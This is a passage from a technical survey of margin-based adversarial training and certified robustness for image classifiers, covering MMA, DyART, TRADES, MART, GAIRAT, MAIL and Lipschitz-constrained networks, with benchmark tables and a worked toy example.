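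The evidence for robustness is weak because the attacks were FGSM and its iterated version. On ImageNet with ε = 0.1, accuracy under FGSM was 44% with the margin loss and 33% with cross-entropy. Networks trained with plain cross-entropy have almost no robustness, so an attack that leaves one at 33% accuracy is too weak to test a defence. The margin loss may be more useful against wrong labels. With 80% noise in the MNIST training labels, test accuracy was 96.4% with the Euclidean version of the loss and 93.9% with cross-entropy.

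### Max-margin adversarial training

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, replace the estimate at x with a search for the boundary. Their method, Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, starts from the objective

Σ over correct examples of max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β Σ over wrong examples of L(x),

where L is the cross-entropy and β a weight. The threshold d_max plays the role of γ. Once an example is at least d_max from the boundary, it no longer affects the first sum, and a misclassified example only has to become correct.

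Using d(x) as a loss is difficult because training requires its gradient with respect to the weights. In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker's region does not depend on the weights, so Danskin's theorem lets us differentiate the loss at the worst point while holding that point fixed. The theorem does not apply to d(x) because the weights appear in the constraint that defines it, so every update moves the decision boundary and changes the set of successful perturbations.

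Ding and colleagues obtain the gradient from two facts about the nearest boundary point, x̂ = x + δ*. The score gap at x̂ is zero and must remain zero as the boundary moves. And because x̂ is the nearest such point, the path to it leads in the direction in which the gap falls fastest per unit of length. Suppose a small weight change raises the gap at the old x̂ by some amount. The boundary then retreats until the gap has fallen by that amount again, and the distance it retreats is the amount divided by the slope. Hence

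∇_θ d(x) = C ∇_θ m(x̂),

where C is a positive number that depends on the example. For the Euclidean norm, C is 1/‖∇_x m(x̂)‖₂. To increase the margin, it is enough to increase the score gap at the shortest successful perturbation, which is a form of adversarial training with a separate radius for every example.

The example network confirms the formula. If a is the coefficient of the left-hand unit, the left boundary lies at a distance of 0.5 + 2.5/a. At a = 4, raising a shortens this distance at a rate of 2.5/16, or 0.156. The formula gives the same rate, because the gap at x = −1.125 falls by 0.625 for each unit of a and has a slope of 4 there, and 0.625/4 is 0.156.

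The proof assumes that the shortest perturbation δ* is unique, that the norm and the score gap have continuous second derivatives near it, and that a certain matrix of derivatives is invertible. ReLU networks and the maximum norm both violate the smoothness assumption. For ReLU networks, Ding and colleagues prove a weaker result that also requires δ* to be unique. They show that some direction in weight space lowers the loss at δ*, and that lowering this loss increases the margin. If δ* is not unique, the margin may not increase. With a = 5/3, the boundary of the example network is 2.0 away on both sides of x = 0, so pushing it back on only one side leaves the margin at 2.0.

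The score gap has another drawback as a training signal, since its gradient jumps whenever a different wrong class takes second place. MMA therefore uses a soft version,

m_soft(x) = z_y(x) − log Σ over i ≠ y of exp(z_i(x)),

which lies between m(x) − log(K − 1) and m(x). The soft gap reaches zero no later than the true gap on the way out from x, so the distance to the soft boundary is a lower bound on d(x). The soft boundary also has a simple meaning. It consists of the points at which the network gives the true class a probability of exactly one half, and the cross-entropy is log 2. At such a point, the gradient of the cross-entropy is exactly half the gradient of −m_soft, so Ding and colleagues can simply minimise the cross-entropy there. With ten classes, the true score gap on the soft boundary can be as high as log 9, or about 2.2.

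One training step then works as follows:

1. Sort the batch into correctly and wrongly classified images.
2. For each correct image, run PGD with the perturbation length stored for that image in the previous epoch.
3. Search along the straight line from the image through the PGD point, using ten bisection steps, until the soft gap is zero. Store the length of this perturbation.
4. Keep the perturbed images whose length is below d_max. Lower the cross-entropy on them with weight 2/3, on the correct unperturbed images with weight 1/3 and on the misclassified images with weight 1.

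Ding and colleagues added the term for correctly classified unperturbed images after finding that, without it, the loss became very flat between an image and its perturbed copy. PGD then made little progress during training and estimated δ* poorly. The extra term made the loss steeper. With d_max = 32/255, it lowered clean accuracy from 86.11% to 84.36% and raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 46.31% to 47.18%. Clean accuracy fell even though the term lowers the clean loss, apparently because the term also strengthened the attack used in training.

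### A search that starts in the wrong direction

MMA's theorem applies to the shortest successful perturbation, but the search may return a longer one. On the example network, PGD from x = 0 with a length of 1 moves to x = 1, where the prediction is still correct. Bisection continues to the right until the gap is zero at x = 2, so the search returns 2.0. This is no better than the first-order estimate, although it took many more gradient computations. Training then lowers the loss at x = 2, where the left-hand unit is off, so the update does not change the coefficient that determines the true margin. If d_max is 1.5, the example drops out of the margin term, because the search finds no error to the right within the allowed length.

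A random start can correct the mistake. With a stored length of 2, a uniformly random starting point is left of −0.5 with probability 3/8. From there, PGD moves to x = −2, where the prediction is wrong, and bisection towards the input finds the boundary at −1.125.

The distance to the decision boundary is at most the length of any successful perturbation, so a search for the shortest one can overestimate the distance but not underestimate it. A certificate, such as one based on a Lipschitz constant (a limit on how fast the network's output can change), gives a lower bound on the distance. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that δ* is optimal, and note that PGD training likewise cannot guarantee that it finds its inner maximum.

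### MMA against fixed-radius training

Ding and colleagues compared MMA with PGD training at fixed radii, using a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. They attacked each network with ten 100-step PGD runs from random starts and with perturbations computed for 31 other models, and counted an image as robust only if every attack failed. The table shows some of their results. The average covers eight radii from 4/255 to 32/255, and "ramped" means the training radius grew from zero over the first 50 epochs.

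| Training | Clean | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | Average robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, radius 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 20.03% |
| PGD, radius 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 23.21% |
| PGD, radius 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% | 9.83% |
| PGD, radius 24/255, ramped | 58.36% | 41.13% | 23.76% | 22.55% |
| MMA, d_max = 12/255 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% | 19.15% |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 22.51% |

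MMA's main advantage is that its threshold, d_max, does not need careful tuning. Raising d_max from 12/255 to 32/255 lowers clean accuracy by four points, while PGD training at 24/255 fails completely. With the larger threshold, MMA has almost the same clean accuracy as PGD training with a radius of 8/255, and it is slightly more accurate at 8/255 and much more accurate at 16/255. A published TRADES network did better in the same comparison, with 84.92% clean accuracy, 52.92% at 8/255 and 23.65% on average.

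PGD appears to have overstated MMA's robustness. With d_max = 32/255 and no extra clean term, accuracy at 8/255 was 53.70% when the attacks used the network's own gradients and 46.31% when perturbations from other models were also included. Adding the clean term narrowed the gap to about three points. A gradient-free attack on 100 test images found no errors that PGD had missed, and Ding and colleagues concluded that gradient masking was unlikely.

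Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, retrained MMA on a larger network and tested it with AutoAttack. At 8/255 its accuracy was 44.02%, compared with 53.20% for PGD training at a fixed radius. They tuned every method for accuracy at 8/255, which does not suit MMA because it is designed to do well across many radii. But fixed-radius training was more accurate at all five radii they tested, from 2/255 to 16/255, and on clean inputs. MMA's advantage at large radii therefore disappeared with a stronger attack and a better-trained baseline.

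### Fixed-radius training as margin maximisation

Ding and colleagues also use the margin to explain what ordinary adversarial training does. Suppose training uses −m as its loss and a fixed radius ε, and let ρ be the highest loss in the region before an update. The points with a loss of ρ form a surface around the input. An update that lowers the highest loss in the region cannot bring this surface closer. How this affects the margin depends on where the surface lies relative to the decision boundary, on which the loss is zero:

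- If ε equals the margin, then ρ = 0, the surface is the decision boundary, and the update increases the margin.
- If ε is smaller than the margin, then ρ is at most zero and the surface lies no further out than the boundary. Its distance is a lower bound on the margin.
- If ε is larger than the margin, then ρ is at least zero and the surface lies no nearer than the boundary. Its distance is an upper bound, and raising an upper bound need not raise the margin.

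For ε = 1.5, the example network is in the unfavourable case, since its margin of 1.125 is smaller than ε. The lowest gap in the region is −1.5, at x = −1.5. Changing the constant from 2.5 to 1.75 and the left-hand coefficient from 4 to 3 raises the lowest gap to −1.25, so the worst-case loss falls, but the boundary moves from −1.125 to −1.083 and the margin shrinks. For ε = 1, an update that lowers the worst-case loss may still shrink the margin, but the margin has to stay above 1.

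The argument holds approximately with cross-entropy in place of −m if ε is no larger than the distance to the soft boundary. Cross-entropy and −m_soft have input gradients in the same direction, and PGD uses only the signs of the input gradient, so both losses lead to the same perturbations.

If this reading is right, training should start with a small radius, because nearly all margins are small early in training. The results at 24/255 support this. Training with a constant radius made no progress, while ramping the radius up from zero produced a usable classifier. The ramp uses one schedule for all examples, while MMA in effect gives each example its own.

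It also predicts that fixed-radius training neglects examples close to the boundary. Ding and colleagues tracked the Euclidean margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. After PGD training with a radius of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with d_max = 3.0. PGD training also pushed some margins beyond 2.5, so it continued to improve examples that were already robust. This is a hard case for fixed-radius training because the radius was five times the 0.5 that Ganz and colleagues used in their Euclidean tests.

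### How fast the boundary moves

The theorem on fixed radii leaves open how often an update actually brings the boundary closer to a vulnerable example. Xu and colleagues measure this with the speed of the boundary relative to an input, the rate at which d(x) changes as the weights θ change over time t:

speed = ∇_θ m(x̂) · θ′(t)/‖∇_x m(x̂)‖_q.

A positive speed means the boundary is moving away from x. The formula combines MMA's margin gradient with the direction of the update, and Xu and colleagues extend it to the maximum norm, which MMA's proof excludes. At the nearest boundary point in that norm, the score gap has zero slope in every coordinate that has moved by less than the full distance. Only the coordinates that have moved by the full distance therefore determine the speed, and the norm's corners do not affect the formula. The formula also holds at a boundary point that is only locally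 nearest, which is usually the most a search can guarantee. However, the nearest point may jump to a distant part of the boundary as the boundary moves, and the distance then stops changing smoothly.

They measured the boundary's speed during one update of PGD training on one batch, starting from two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks. The first had been trained normally and had no robustness, while the second had been trained adversarially and had 42% robust accuracy. The boundary moved closer to 28.8% of the images with a margin below 8/255 in the first network, and to 29.4% of them in the second. The update had been computed on these same images, so it reduced the margins of more than a quarter of the vulnerable images it was meant to protect.

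Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), their remedy, adds to the clean cross-entropy a cost on each margin R:

h(R) = exp(−αR)/α if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise.

The slope of this loss is −exp(−αR), so the total loss falls only if the sum of exp(−αR) × speed over the batch is positive. The boundary can move closer to some images if it retreats enough from others, but the images with the smallest margins have the greatest weight in the sum. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, with α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, an image on the boundary has only 1.2 times the weight of one at the threshold, so the loss is close to MMA's hinge. On Tiny-ImageNet, with α = 5 and r₀ = 32/255, the ratio is 1.9.

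DyART differs from MMA more clearly in how it computes the gradient. MMA minimises plain cross-entropy at the perturbed image, which drops the factor C, and Xu and colleagues object that it therefore does not follow the gradient of the margin. DyART keeps the factor 1/‖∇_x m(x̂)‖_q. This gives more influence on the update to images whose score gap changes slowly near the boundary, because a small rise in the gap moves the boundary a long way.

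To find x̂, DyART runs 20 iterations of an adapted version of FAB, AutoAttack's nearest-point search. FAB normally linearises the boundary with every wrong class, which takes a gradient per class. DyART replaces the score gap with the soft gap

z_y(x) − (1/β) log Σ over i ≠ y of exp(βz_i(x)),

so that each iteration costs about as much as a PGD step, whatever the number of classes. With β = 5 and ten classes, the true gap on the soft boundary is at most 0.44, a fifth of MMA's maximum. The cost h applies only to images with a positive soft gap, so training begins with ten epochs of ordinary cross-entropy to produce enough of them.

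Xu and colleagues obtained these accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, fixed radius | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| MMA | 83.22% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 13.78% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 20.79% |

DyART's robust accuracy at 8/255 is more than ten points higher than MMA's, but only 0.4 points higher than that of TRADES and 1.5 higher than that of fixed-radius training. TRADES is ahead at 12/255 and 16/255. DyART's 2.6-point lead over TRADES in clean accuracy is more convincing. In the same comparison, GAIRAT, which weights each image by a cruder measure of distance, the number of attack steps needed to change its label, reached only 38.16% at 8/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, DyART had the highest clean accuracy, 49.71%, and the highest robust accuracy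 at every radius, but it led the next method by only 0.23 points at 8/255. With additional generated training images, DyART reached 63.89% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 93.69% on clean images.

DyART reduced the conflict between images but did not remove it. On the ordinarily trained network, DyART moved the boundary closer to 15.3% of the images with margins below 4/255, compared with 29.2% for PGD training.

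### Which components matter

DyART differs from the loss of Elsayed and colleagues in several ways. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) tried to separate the effects of these differences by adding DyART's components to the older loss. They trained VGG-16, a comparatively small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and tested it at 8/255 with AutoAttack and with APGD-CE, the member of AutoAttack that maximises the cross-entropy. Their version of the older loss measures distance only at the input and only to the highest-scoring wrong class. Unlike Xu and colleagues, they used neither weight averaging nor generated images. In the table, λ is the weight of the margin term, "burn-in" is an initial period of ordinary training, and each row shows the network with the best APGD-CE accuracy.

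| Training | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Large-margin loss, λ = 25 | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| with burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| with burn-in and exponential cost, λ = 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| with burn-in and exponential cost, λ = 1,000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| with FAB distances | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| with FAB distances and soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
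| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

Brooks and colleagues conclude that burn-in and the exponential cost help, that a more accurate distance does not necessarily help, and that an accurate margin gradient helps greatly. The first three conclusions rest on differences under APGD-CE between networks that have essentially no accuracy under AutoAttack, so these differences may measure gradient masking rather than robustness. The case for the exponential cost is even weaker, because it slightly lowered accuracy at λ = 25, and the jump to 49.26% came from raising λ to 1,000. They did not run the original hinge at λ = 1,000, and their search over its weight stopped at 25.

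The drop from 49.26% to 0.13% is consistent with the logits having grown large enough to mask the gradient, and freezing the denominator of the first-order estimate encourages this growth. Croce and Hein demonstrated such masking on a defence by Atzmon and colleagues, also a margin method, which moves the decision boundary away from an input at a point that may not be the nearest. DyART's gradient avoids the problem because it uses the score gap at the boundary, which is zero and stays zero when all the logits are scaled, so the update gains nothing from scaling them.

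This argument supports the fourth conclusion, that the margin gradient accounts for DyART's robustness, but no run changes the gradient alone. DyART also differs from the variant with FAB distances and the soft boundary in its burn-in, cost function and weight. DyART's robustness came with a 16-point drop in clean accuracy compared with cross-entropy training, and the DyART network with the best clean accuracy, 84.89%, was correct on only 0.01% of images under AutoAttack.

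## Losses on the gap between class scores

The score gap takes far less computation than the distance to the boundary, but multiplying all logits by ten makes the gap ten times larger without moving the boundary. Turning the logits into probabilities doesn't remove the problem, since on the example network at x = 0 the same scaling raises the probability of the true class from 0.88 to almost exactly 1. Training can therefore lower a loss on the gap at x just by making the weights larger.

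Scaling up the logits is harmless when the loss uses the lowest gap in the perturbation region. If that gap is positive, the input is already robust, and scaling only widens the gap. If it is negative, scaling makes it more negative and the loss rises. But in practice, training uses the lowest gap that an attack finds, and the scale of the logits can affect which perturbation the attack finds. Dividing the gap by an upper bound on how fast it can change also removes the effect of scaling, because scaling multiplies both by the same factor.

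### TRADES

TRADES, a baseline in several of the comparisons so far, penalises the change in the network's output between an image and its attacked copy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived it from a split of the robust error, which is the share of inputs whose region contains at least one misclassified point. Either the network misclassifies such an input already, or it classifies the input correctly but the region reaches the decision boundary. The share of inputs in the first case is the natural error, and the share in the second is the boundary error. No input falls under both, so

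robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The boundary error is also the difference between clean accuracy and true robust accuracy.

Lowering either the natural error or the boundary error can raise the other. In an example by Zhang, Xing and colleagues, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches every ε. A classifier that follows every switch has a natural error of 0 and a boundary error of 1, because every input lies within ε of a switch. A classifier that always predicts the same label has a natural error of 1/2 and a boundary error of 0, so its robust error is lower.

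Both errors are counts and have no useful gradient, so each needs a smooth substitute. For two classes, let f be a score whose sign is the prediction, and let φ be a positive, decreasing function with φ(0) ≥ 1, such as log₂(1 + exp(−t)). If the region reaches the boundary, it contains a point x′ with f(x)f(x′) ≤ 0. At that point, φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) is at least 1 for any positive constant λ. The largest value of this expression in the region, averaged over the inputs, is therefore an upper bound on the boundary error. Zhang, Xing and colleagues also prove that no bound of this kind can be tighter for every data distribution.

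With more than two classes, they use the cross-entropy L for the natural error and the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the boundary error:

L(x) + β max over x′ in B(x) of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)).

Here β is 1/λ, p(x) is the vector of class probabilities, and KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k/q_k), which is zero only when p and q are equal. The label appears only in the first term, so training can also apply the second term to unlabelled images.

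On the example network, the divergence from x = 0 is 0.067 at x = 1 and 0.168 at x = −1, the worst point. With β = 6, the loss is 0.127 + 6 × 0.168, or about 1.14. The divergence is smallest at x itself, where its gradient is zero, so TRADES adds a little Gaussian noise before starting PGD. On this network, PGD reaches x = 1 if the noise is to the right, but if the noise is to the left and the steps are small, it gets only as far as x = −0.5. The divergence is positive there because the gap has risen to 2.5, although this gain in confidence is harmless.

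The weight β controls the trade-off. Zhang, Xing and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, or about 8/255, and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD:

| β | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β to 1 adds about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, but raising it from 4 to 5 adds only a third of a point for each point lost. On MNIST, an easier task, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points and raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65%.

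On a wide residual network with β = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for ordinary PGD training. Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered the robust accuracy of TRADES by only 0.2 points. In the same comparison, the gradient-norm penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez had 0% robust accuracy.

TRADES's lead of almost ten points over PGD training shrank in later work. Under AutoAttack, it was 4.9 points in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) and only 1.1 points in experiments by Xu and colleagues. Part of the original difference probably came from the training recipe. According to *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, PGD training with early stopping matches the gains of almost all proposed improvements, including TRADES. The two methods had also used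 different weight decay, different starting noise for the attack and different settings for batch normalisation, a layer that standardises activations.

The divergence may work less well for tasks with many classes. *THAT* (2021) points out that classes with almost zero probability can then make up most of the TRADES penalty, although they hardly matter for the prediction.

### Weighting examples by how vulnerable they are

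TRADES gives every training image the same β. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) asked whether all images matter equally. They adversarially trained a small network on CIFAR-10 until it classified 87% of the training images correctly. They then retrained the network, treating either the misclassified 13% or an equally large set of correctly classified images differently from the rest.

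Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed sharply lowered robustness, but leaving the correctly classified ones unperturbed barely changed it. Attacking the misclassified images with FGSM instead of PGD made almost no difference. Adding a divergence term to the loss on misclassified images improved robustness considerably, and more than adding it to the loss on correctly classified images.

Their method, misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), therefore weights the divergence by 1 − p_y(x), the probability that the network gives to wrong classes on the unperturbed image:

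−log p_y(x′) − log(1 − max over i ≠ y of p_i(x′)) + β(1 − p_y(x)) KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)).

PGD finds x′ by maximising the ordinary cross-entropy. The second term lowers the probability of the most likely wrong class. With two classes, the second term equals the first, so their sum is twice the cross-entropy. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives β = 6 as the original setting. On the example network, the weight at x = 0 is 0.12, and it would be almost zero if all logits were ten times larger.

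If the network misclassifies x, the weighted divergence pulls the prediction at x′ towards a wrong answer. *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (2023) argues that this alignment between misclassified examples is unnecessary or even harmful.

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) weights the adversarial loss itself. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, observed that even large networks fail to fit all the attacked training images in 100 epochs. Late in training, most images withstand the attack, and the authors argue that these images crowd out the few vulnerable ones. They measure an image's distance from the boundary by κ, the number of PGD steps, out of at most K, for which the prediction stays correct. In their main experiments the weight is

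ω = [1 + tanh(5(1 − 2κ/K))]/2,

rescaled so that the weights in each batch add up to 1. With K = 10, ω is almost 1 for a misclassified image, 0.5 for κ = 5 and 0.00005 for an image that withstands all ten steps. An image of the last kind has about 1/22,000 of the weight of a misclassified one, so GAIRAT all but removes it from training.

GAIRAT's weighting is risky when PGD misses an error. On the example network with the constant 1.75, PGD from x = 0 goes to x = 1 and misses the error at x = −1, so GAIRAT gives this vulnerable input the smallest possible weight. Wang, Liu and colleagues found a similar case on CIFAR-10, where PGD stalled after 14 steps and had not fooled the network after 50. A version with momentum and a better step size succeeded at step 15.

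Their alternative, margin-aware instance reweighting learning (MAIL), uses the gap between class probabilities at the attacked image:

PM = p_y(x′) − max over i ≠ y of p_i(x′),

ω = 1/(1 + exp(γ(PM − b))).

The probabilistic margin PM varies continuously between −1 and 1 and does not depend on how many steps the attack took. In the case that GAIRAT neglects, the attacked point x = 1 has a PM of 0.12, and its weight before rescaling is 0.44 with γ = 2 and b = 0. But PM is not a distance either, since scaling the logits changes it.

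### Stronger attacks on GAIRAT

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reported that a wide residual network reached 57.81% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 51.96% for ordinary adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell by only 1.17 points. They presented these results as evidence that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not inevitable.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained GAIRAT and repeated the attack, multiplying all logits by ten during the search for perturbations. Accuracy fell to 43.89%, from the 53.76% reported in the original paper for the end of training. The same change weakened the attack on ordinary adversarial training, raising accuracy from 46.73% to 52.61%. Under its worst attack in these tests, GAIRAT was less robust than ordinary adversarial training, which it was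 meant to improve. A 200-step PGD attack had not exposed this weakness.

Hitaj and colleagues attribute the drop to gradient masking. Larger logits may help the attack here because the gradient of the cross-entropy combines the directions towards all wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities. If a network spreads its probability over many classes, PGD follows a compromise between these directions. Multiplying the logits by ten concentrates the weight on the wrong class with the highest score, which is usually the easiest to reach.

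An attack that lowers the score gap directly should then also work well, and Wang, Liu and colleagues found that it does. They tested a ResNet-18 with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which is of this kind, and measured 39.86% accuracy for GAIRAT and 51.61% for ordinary adversarial training. The table gives their other results for the same network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
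|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.86% | 48.91% | 44.90% |
| TRADES | 84.00% | 52.66% | 48.10% |
| MART | 82.28% | 53.50% | 48.40% |
| GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 33.35% |
| MAIL with adversarial training | 84.52% | 55.25% | 44.22% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 81.84% | 53.68% | 50.60% |

GAIRAT's lead of 5.9 points over ordinary adversarial training under PGD becomes a deficit of 11.6 points under AutoAttack.

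In the final version of their paper, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues concede that GAIRAT does not perform equally well against all attacks. They attribute this to a mismatch between the training and test attacks, and argue that no defence trained on one attack can be expected to withstand all others. But ordinary adversarial training also uses PGD, and it loses only 4 points when AutoAttack replaces PGD in testing, compared with 21 for GAIRAT.

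They also tested a variant that trains on both PGD and Carlini–Wagner perturbations, with 500,000 additional images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 59.64%, compared with 59.53% for the same base method without the reweighting or the Carlini–Wagner attack. Almost none of the variant's robustness seems to come from the reweighting.

MAIL only partly fixes the problem. Combined with ordinary adversarial training, it gains 6.3 points under PGD but loses 0.7 under AutoAttack, a milder version of GAIRAT's pattern. This version uses γ = 10 and b = −0.5, so its largest weight is millions of times its smallest. The version combined with TRADES applies the weights only to the divergence and uses γ = 2 and b = 0, which limits the ratio to about 7. It gains 2.5 points under AutoAttack on the ResNet-18 and 0.5 on a wide residual network. Moderate weights therefore look safer than extreme ones, although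 the two versions also differ in their base loss.

The gain on the ResNet-18 also comes with a 2.2-point drop in clean accuracy. In the experiments of Zhang, Xing and colleagues, raising β from 2 to 4 increased robust accuracy by nearly the same amount for each point of clean accuracy lost, so a larger β might have achieved much the same result without any weights.

### From a score gap to a guarantee

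The losses so far evaluate the gap at points that an attack finds, so none of them proves anything about the rest of the region. A limit on how fast the gap can change does give a proof. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of the gap if

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

The gap at x′ is then at least m(x) − L‖x − x′‖. It stays positive as long as ‖x − x′‖ < m(x)/L, so m(x)/L is a certified radius. For a linear classifier, L is the dual norm of the weights, and the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary.

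On the example network, the steepest slope of the gap is 4, so L = 4 and the certified radius at x = 0 is 2/4 = 0.5, less than half of the true 1.125. This radius is calculated as if the gap fell at a rate of 4 from the start, but the gap rises as x moves from 0 to −0.5 and falls only after that. A constant for a smaller neighbourhood wouldn't help here, because any neighbourhood that extends beyond −0.5 includes the steep slope.

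The exact constant of a large network is hard to compute, so methods usually multiply the constants of its layers. In the Euclidean norm, the example network's first layer has weights 1 and −1 and a constant of √2, and its second has weights −1 and −4 and a constant of √17. Their product is 5.83, which certifies a radius of only 0.34. The product is larger than the exact constant of 4 because it allows for both units being on at once, which never happens in this network.

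Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used the relation between the gap and the Lipschitz constant to compute a lower bound on the size of any successful perturbation, and introduced a training procedure that enlarges this bound. The bound leads directly to a loss. For two classes, one replaces the gap m in the cross-entropy with m − εL:

log(1 + exp(−(m(x) − εL))).

This loss is certified because the gap is at least m(x) − εL everywhere in the region. On the example network with ε = 1, the certified loss is 2.13, while the true worst-case loss is 0.47. Training can lower the certified loss by widening the gap or reducing L. Multiplying the logits by ten raises it to 20, so scaling no longer lowers the loss on an input that lacks a certificate.

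With more than two classes, L must be a Lipschitz constant for the difference between two logits. If the logit vector has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant L_z, each difference has a constant of at most √2 L_z, so the certified radius is m(x)/(√2 L_z).

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) introduced GloRo networks, which build the certificate into the classifier. They have an extra output class that gets the highest score whenever the gap is too small to certify the radius ε, and they are trained with an ordinary classification loss. If images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, there is a classifier that can be certified on all of them using a global Lipschitz constant, meaning one valid for all inputs.

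In experiments, GloRo networks came closer to this ideal than conventionally trained networks did. Their global bound was several orders of magnitude smaller. A lower bound on the constant near the test inputs was 6% to 35% of the global upper bound, compared with almost 0% in conventional networks. The global bound therefore overstates the local constant by at most a factor of 3 to 17 in GloRo networks, but is too loose to be useful in conventional ones. GloRo networks also outperformed BCP, which uses tighter local constants in both training and certification, so a looser bound can give a better training loss.

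### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

A designer can bound L through the network's architecture instead of penalising it. A layer that multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix preserves Euclidean lengths, so a network made of such layers and suitable activations has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 however it is trained. Training then cannot scale up the logits, so any loss that widens the gap also enlarges the certified radius. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on ten years of this work, that each certificate requires only one forward pass.

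*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) finds in both theory and experiment that these networks have too little capacity to learn large margins between class scores. That paper introduces BRONet, and *LipNeXt* (2026) lists the results of two earlier designs, AOL and SLL. The table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified accuracy at three Euclidean radii.

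| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (2022) | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL (2023) | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet (2025) | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |

BRONet scores ten points higher than AOL on clean images and 6.6 points higher at the smallest radius, but 6.5 points lower at the largest. LipNeXt, a design that scales to billions of parameters, improves on earlier networks at every radius on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet except 108/255 on CIFAR-10, where AOL again does better.

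Training settings also determine how a network trades accuracy against robustness. In *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025), a 1-Lipschitz network with fewer than three million parameters reached 91.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 when tuned for accuracy. A version tuned for robustness reached 74% clean and 64.3% certified accuracy. The Lipschitz constraint therefore does not prevent accurate classification, but training for wide gaps between class scores lowers accuracy.

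Larger networks alone may not improve the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. As LipNeXt grew further, its clean accuracy kept rising but its certified accuracy fell, which the paper attributes to robust overfitting on a small dataset. The paper on orthogonal convolutions concludes that robust training needs about ten times more data and larger networks than it uses now.

These Euclidean radii are small when converted to the maximum norm. A box of half-width ε in d dimensions has its corners at a Euclidean distance of ε√d from its center. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, a certificate at a Euclidean radius of 108/255 therefore covers a box of half-width just under 2/255, and covering a box of half-width 8/255 would require a radius of 443/255. BRONet certifies 42.5% of the images at the Euclidean radius of 108/255, while networks trained with convex relaxations for the maximum norm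 certify about 63% at 2/255 in that norm.

### Exact distances inside a linear region

A Lipschitz constant does not show where the gap is steep. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) uses the gap's slope near the input. A ReLU network is linear on any set of inputs that share an on/off pattern, so the paper applies the linear-classifier formula for the distance to the decision boundary within the input's linear region. If that distance is shorter than the distance to the edge of the region, it is the exact input-space margin. Otherwise, the distance to the edge is a lower bound on the margin.

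On the example network at x = 1, the gap is 1 and its slope has size 1, so the boundary of the linear piece is 1.0 away. The edge of the region, at −0.5, is farther away, at a distance of 1.5, so the margin is exactly 1.0. At x = 0, the edge is only 0.5 away and the boundary of the linear piece is 2.0 away, so the method certifies a radius of 0.5, the same as with L = 4.

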